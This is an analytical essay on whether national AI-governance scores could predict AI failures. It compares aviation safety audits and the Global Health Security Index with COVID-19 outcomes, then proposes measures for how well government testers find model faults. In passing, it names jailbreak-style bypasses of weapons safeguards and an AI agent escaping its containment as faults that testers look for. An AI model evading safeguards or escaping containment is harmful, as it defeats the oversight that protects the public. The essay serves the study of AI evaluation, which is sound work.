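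The World Internet Conference set out to assess whole countries, including their companies and universities, so crediting the company fits that aim. But an analyst who used indicator 2.3 to compare governments' evaluation capacity would partly be measuring the size of each country's AI industry.

### What the tiers leave out

The assessment treats spending only as a yes-or-no matter. One condition is met if a government has published a dedicated budget for AI governance, and another if it funds AI safety research. A budget of £66,000 would meet the first condition just as the UK institute's £66 million does. None of the 130 conditions records what a state spends on national models or compares spending on models with spending on tests, so the assessment cannot show whether a government is building models faster than it is learning to test them.

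The conditions also leave out how many unreleased models a government's testers examined and how deep their access was. The tiers would also be slow to change if testers stopped publishing, because reports published since January 2024 still count. For example, the US centre's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models could support the country's tiers even after the administration halted publication in June 2026.

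Another problem with using the tiers for prediction is that a failure can raise a country's score. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official record of receiving or handling a specific AI incident since 2024, so a country where nothing had gone wrong could not qualify. The rule makes sense as proof that a reporting system works, but a researcher checking whether high scores go with few failures would have to remove such conditions first.

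The assessment also has strengths that a predictive study would need. The authors publish their rules, so others can repeat the scoring, and they do not treat a new law as proof that anyone enforces it. They plan to publish annually, and if later editions keep the same rules, researchers could compare the 2026 tiers with what happens in 2027 and 2028.

### Audit scores and aircraft accidents

Aviation has had country scores for much longer. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an ICAO document, with audit data to the end of 2010, which claims that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates". The quoted claim doesn't include the sample, the method or the size of the effect, so it is unclear whether ICAO allowed for differences in wealth between states.

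ICAO made a broader case when it marked 25 years of audits. It took the lowest rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999 and calculated how many accidents that rate would have produced as traffic grew. The actual number fell. ICAO (2025) attributes the difference to several efforts by states, the industry and itself, including the audits. Its audit report for 2022 to 2024 also mentions better technology.

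This comparison shows that flying became safer, but not how much the audits contributed. Aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training could have improved over the same period without the audits. The projection also assumes that the accident rate would never have fallen below its lowest pre-1999 level, which seems unlikely given how quickly the technology was changing.

Researchers could learn more by comparing states. ICAO has audited 187 states, and 133 of them score at least 60%. The simplest study would compare accident rates in those 133 states with rates in the other 54. A lower rate among the 133 would be consistent with ICAO's claim, but it could also reflect income, because rich states can afford more inspectors and their airlines can afford newer aircraft and better training. A fair study would compare states with similar incomes, fleets, terrain and weather.

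It could also follow the same state over time, since terrain stays the same and income usually changes slowly. Scores change enough to make this possible. Comparing audits from 2022 to 2024 with earlier ones, ICAO found 25 increases, averaging 11.16 points, and 17 decreases, averaging 16.98. The net result was a fall of about 0.2 points per audit, so the latest three years did not show the average gain that ICAO found over the whole decade. A state's accident record should therefore be compared with its score at the time, because a score from ten years earlier may describe a very different authority.

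Fatal accidents are rare, which makes even a careful study difficult. Suppose a small state oversees 20,000 flights a year and its true rate is one fatal accident per million flights. Over five years it can expect 0.1 accidents and has a 90% chance of none. If its flights were five times as dangerous, it would still have a 61% chance of none. Most small states will have no fatal accidents whether their oversight is good or bad, so researchers need many states, many years or a more common outcome.

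Serious incidents that kill nobody are more common, but their records are worse. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines accident data from several countries, cites an ICAO working paper on 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023. Only 57% had a published final report, leaving about 116 without one. The working paper attributes this to limited capacity and uneven compliance with the international rules on investigations. States also score lowest on accident investigation in the audits, averaging 56.05%.

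The missing reports matter because a state with weak oversight may also investigate badly. If researchers relied on published reports, that state could appear to have fewer failures than a better-run one. The score might then seem useless, or even predict the wrong result, because the accident data was incomplete.

Researchers also have to decide which state's score to use. An airline from one state may crash in another while flying an aircraft registered in a third. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* cautions that a significant safety concern, its most serious warning about a state, does not necessarily mean that the state's airlines or airports are deficient. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained unresolved in six states. An airline in one of these states may still operate safely because of its own standards or checks by foreign regulators.

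Audits may well prevent accidents, because they expose missing inspections and unqualified inspectors, and correcting these problems probably helps at least sometimes. But this inference is based on how oversight works. ICAO's worldwide comparison and a brief claim of correlation do not establish how much safer a state scoring 80% is than one scoring 60%.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

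Public health offers a better-documented case, because a pandemic began soon after a major index came out. The Washington-based Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University released the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It used public information to score how well countries could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It also covered their health systems, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability to biological threats.

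The index did poorly in early comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* examined the index and the Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting experts review a country's health defences with its officials. It compared both with how long each country took to confirm its first case and with its deaths per million by 11 March and 1 July 2020.

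The study used correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no straight-line relationship. The two scores were strongly correlated with each other, at 0.82. Their correlations with deaths were 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the external evaluation, so countries with higher scores tended, weakly, to report more deaths. Squaring these two correlations shows that the scores accounted for about 10% and 14% of the variation in deaths. Neither score was correlated with the time a country took to detect the virus.

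One score drew on public documents and the other on visits. They agreed closely, but neither predicted these outcomes well, and scores for AI could have the same problem. Two methods can agree because both pick up something like wealth or orderly administration, which may not decide what happens in an emergency.

According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published comparisons found that the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) failed to predict the scale of the epidemic. Several found, unexpectedly, that countries with higher scores tended to have higher mortality. But many of these results depended on the cutoff date researchers used for their data.

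Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked again at major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between the index and deaths per head was 0.52, so better-prepared countries appeared to do worse. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per head. The correlation with the case fatality rate, which is deaths divided by confirmed cases, was −0.74.

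Timing could explain much of the reversal. Countries with more international travel faced a higher risk of importing the virus early. In March 2020 many countries had few deaths because they had few infections, however well they had prepared. By July 2021 the comparison covered more than a year of decisions about hospitals, restrictions and vaccines.

The outcome measure matters as much as the date. Suppose two countries of 10 million people each have 1 million infections and 10,000 deaths from the virus. The first has good laboratories, so it confirms half of its infections and correctly records 90% of its deaths. The second confirms 10% of infections and records 40% of deaths.

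| Outcome measure | Country with good laboratories | Country with poor laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per million people | 900 | 400 |
| Case fatality rate | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Excess deaths per million people | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The pandemic was equally deadly in both countries, but reported deaths make the first look more than twice as bad as the second, and the case fatality rate makes it look more than twice as good. Only excess deaths, those above the number expected from earlier years, show that the toll was equal, assuming that deaths from other causes stayed the same. The −0.74 result may therefore make the index look better than it is, since a country that scores well for detection probably confirms more mild cases. Goldschmidt also found a better correlation with excess deaths, which is more persuasive because that measure depends less on testing.

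Defenders of the index can also argue that it measures a government's capacity, which leaders may fail to use. For example, a president may ignore a country's excellent laboratories. This defence is fair, but it limits what anyone should predict from the index. The same applies to AI, as the UK institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 showed.

Goldschmidt's results weaken the claim that the index was useless, but they don't show that preparedness saved lives. The sample included at most 28 countries, and richer countries may have had both higher scores and healthier populations or better hospitals. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed 59 countries and described the differences in excess mortality as incompletely explained.

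Researchers testing whether an AI score predicts failures should choose the outcome and the closing date before they see the results. Someone who chose either one afterwards might have used the COVID-19 data to show that preparation was harmful, irrelevant or helpful.

### Outcomes that could validate an AI score

The most direct outcome is the number of serious faults that government testers find before a model is released. A serious fault might be a simple way past safeguards against weapons advice, or an agent's ability to escape the system meant to contain it. Testers need a written threshold for "serious" because an institute could otherwise improve its record by counting trivial problems.

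A high count is hard to interpret by itself, because it can mean that the testers are good or that the model is bad. The UK institute's pre-deployment work has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that total cannot show how many remained. Researchers therefore also need the faults that testers missed and someone else found later:

Share found before release = faults found before release ÷ (faults found before release + faults found later)

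If testers find eight serious faults and users or outside researchers find two more, the testers' share is 80%. The formula works only if other people keep looking for faults. Thousands of researchers may probe a famous American chatbot, while almost nobody examines a national model used in a few government offices. Testers who found three faults in the national model would score 100% if nobody else looked for more.

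Two teams testing a model separately can provide an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 serious faults and the second finds 10, including six that the first also found. The second team found half of the faults the first team found, so its 10 are probably about half of all the faults, which would put the total at about 20. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about four. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate is too low when both teams use similar methods or when some faults are very hard to find, because both teams will miss the same ones.

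For dangerous capabilities, a miss would occur if an institute concluded that a model could not complete a certain kind of attack and someone else later showed that it could. Both tests should use the same model version, tools and token limit. Otherwise the later result might reflect extra computing or a new tool more than an error by the institute.

Time to detection is also useful. It could be counted from when testers get access, which measures their speed, or from when the public does, which measures how long people were exposed to an unknown fault. An institute that waits two months for access and then finds a fault in three days would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

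Average detection times can be misleading because an undiscovered fault has no detection date. Suppose two institutes test a model with ten serious faults. Both find the same five after 10 days. The first never finds the rest, and the second finds them after 60 days.

| Measure | First institute | Second institute |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a fault | 10 days | 35 days |
| Share of faults found within 30 days | 50% | 50% |
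| Share of faults found within 90 days | 50% | 100% |

The average makes the first institute look more than three times as fast, although that institute missed half the faults. The share of faults found by a fixed date is a better measure, but calculating it requires knowing how many faults there are. This is easiest in a proficiency test with planted faults and hardest with a real model.

Harm to the public matters most, but it is a poor measure of how well a country tests models. An institute may report a fault that the developer ignores, or a criminal may misuse a model that passed every reasonable test. Researchers could separately record whether testers found a fault, whether the developer fixed it, and whether it caused harm. A government could then see whether it needs better testers or stronger powers over developers.

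### Why few states have the data

Most governments have no dependable way to collect even the last of these. The World Internet Conference placed only six of its 24 countries in tier S or A for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Six also reached those tiers for registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting abnormal behaviour, and seven did for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders. A country that meets the other conditions can reach tier S for incident reporting without a rule that covers near misses, although near misses would be far more numerous than disasters.

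Data on what testers found or missed is scarcer still. Many institutes are only two or three years old and have tested few models. Developers may treat a fault as a commercial secret, and security agencies may classify it. If a developer fixes a fault before release, neither the company nor the institute has much reason to announce it. The successes of government testing are therefore likely to stay private, while later failures may be widely reported.

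Reporting may also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to danger. Aviation researchers cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* found that accidents in the United States help predict later changes in the number of voluntary safety reports. Interviews with pilots in Greece showed that some don't report incidents because they fear blame or damage to their careers. Other researchers found that news coverage of each fatal accident grew between 1996 and 2017, even as these accidents became rarer. AI incident databases that rely on the press will probably have the same weakness, so countries with many technology reporters could seem to have more failures.

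AI failures are also harder to assign to a country. A company in one country may build a model, testers in a second may approve it, and a hospital in a third may use it. Each record should name the developer's country, every government that tested the model and the place where the harm occurred. The World Internet Conference suggests common reporting fields for the systems involved and the type and severity of harm, along with shared records of what evaluators tested and what risks remained. Adding the dates of first access and discovery would let researchers calculate most of the measures above.

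Even with good records, there would be few countries to compare. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.40 in either direction with 24 countries, or about 0.58 with 12. A correlation as strong as the −0.55 that Goldschmidt found would therefore not be significant among a dozen institutes. The World Internet Conference found that high-income countries were better prepared overall, and separating the effect of income would require a larger sample.

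Researchers could get more evidence by studying individual models instead of national averages. If ten institutes each tested 12 models, they would produce 120 results to compare. Researchers could then check whether testers missed fewer faults when they had longer access, a higher token limit or a version with reduced safeguards. The results would not be fully independent, because the same staff would test several models and several institutes might test the same one. Researchers could still identify which parts of a country's score are connected with finding faults, and they could start with the few institutes willing to share their records.
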